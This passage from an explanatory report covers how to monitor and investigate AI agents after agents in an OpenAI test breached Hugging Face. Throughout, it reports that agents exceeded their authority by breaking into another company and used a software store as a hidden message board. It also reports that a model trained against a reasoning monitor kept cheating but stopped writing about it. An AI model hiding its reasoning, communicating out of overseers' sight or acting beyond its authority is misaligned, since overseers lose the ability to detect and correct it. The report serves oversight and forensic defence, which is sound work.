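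Penalising a model for its written reasoning may change what it writes without changing what it does, which is the reason for keeping reasoning out of such penalties. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After strong training of this kind, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. Models can sometimes evade a monitor that reads their reasoning, so a clean report does not prove that the model did not misbehave.

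OpenAI has nevertheless expanded its use of such monitors since the July attack. It wants them to cover every task in which a model has access to tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this claim, and another model might write less openly.

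Staff also have to act on alerts. On 27 June, another of OpenAI's monitoring tools reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. One LessWrong commenter predicts that an employee who handles alerts from hundreds of agents will have to rely on summaries by other models, and that these models may share the sympathetic bias that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

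### What a SOC or regulator can infer

An agent's stated reasons are most useful when they count against it. If an agent writes that an action is outside its authority and the logs show that it then did so anyway, a SOC has good grounds to stop the agent, whatever else may have influenced it. Reasoning that looks harmless deserves much less weight, because the hint tests show that models often leave out things that affected their answers, and a rationale like those of Microsoft's phishing agent can sound sensible even when the verdict is wrong.

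Suppose an agent closes an intrusion alert and writes that the traffic came from the company's own vulnerability scanner. An analyst can check three things:

- The equipment database shows whether the address really belongs to the scanner. If it does, closing the alert was probably right.
- The action log shows whether the agent looked up the address before it closed the alert. If it did not, it may have guessed.
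- A second run, with the address removed from a copy of the database, shows whether the agent would still close the alert. If it would, the stated reason was not needed for the decision.

The first check is enough for most alerts, because the analyst mainly needs to know whether the company is under attack. The second run matters more to whoever decides how far to trust the agent with future alerts. It also matters to a regulator who has to establish what procedure a company applied, because the chain of thought alone can't prove that. An agent may act differently from one run to the next, so the test should include several runs with the address and several without.

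These checks require records that METR often lacked. Its transcripts had no times for individual actions, so it had to estimate them, and it could check its method against only 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts also had gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted and erased recent activity. An organisation that uses agents should therefore keep:

- the complete reasoning, not only a summary, together with the agent's instructions and any messages from other agents;
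- the time of every action, with both the command the agent requested and the command the computer ran;
- the files, accounts and credentials the agent used, and the data it received;
- the exact version and settings of the model, so that an investigator can run it again; and
- a note of every restart or gap in the record.

The agent must not be able to change these logs. A separate system should record them outside the agent's environment, and a digital signature can show whether anyone has altered them later. One commentary on the incident is titled *The agents used better integrity primitives than their operators*. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, but the investigators' evidence had no comparable protection.

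Records from outside the organisation are valuable for the same reason. Hugging Face's logs, which neither the agents nor OpenAI controlled, helped establish who was responsible. A SOC can compare an agent's account with records from the services the agent contacted.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. To investigate motives, researchers need access to the model as well as its logs. OpenAI had good reason to shut down a model that had broken into another company, but it kept an encrypted copy. A regulator could require a company to let investigators run such a copy in a secure environment, where they could change one circumstance at a time to test whether the agents acted for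 the reasons they gave.
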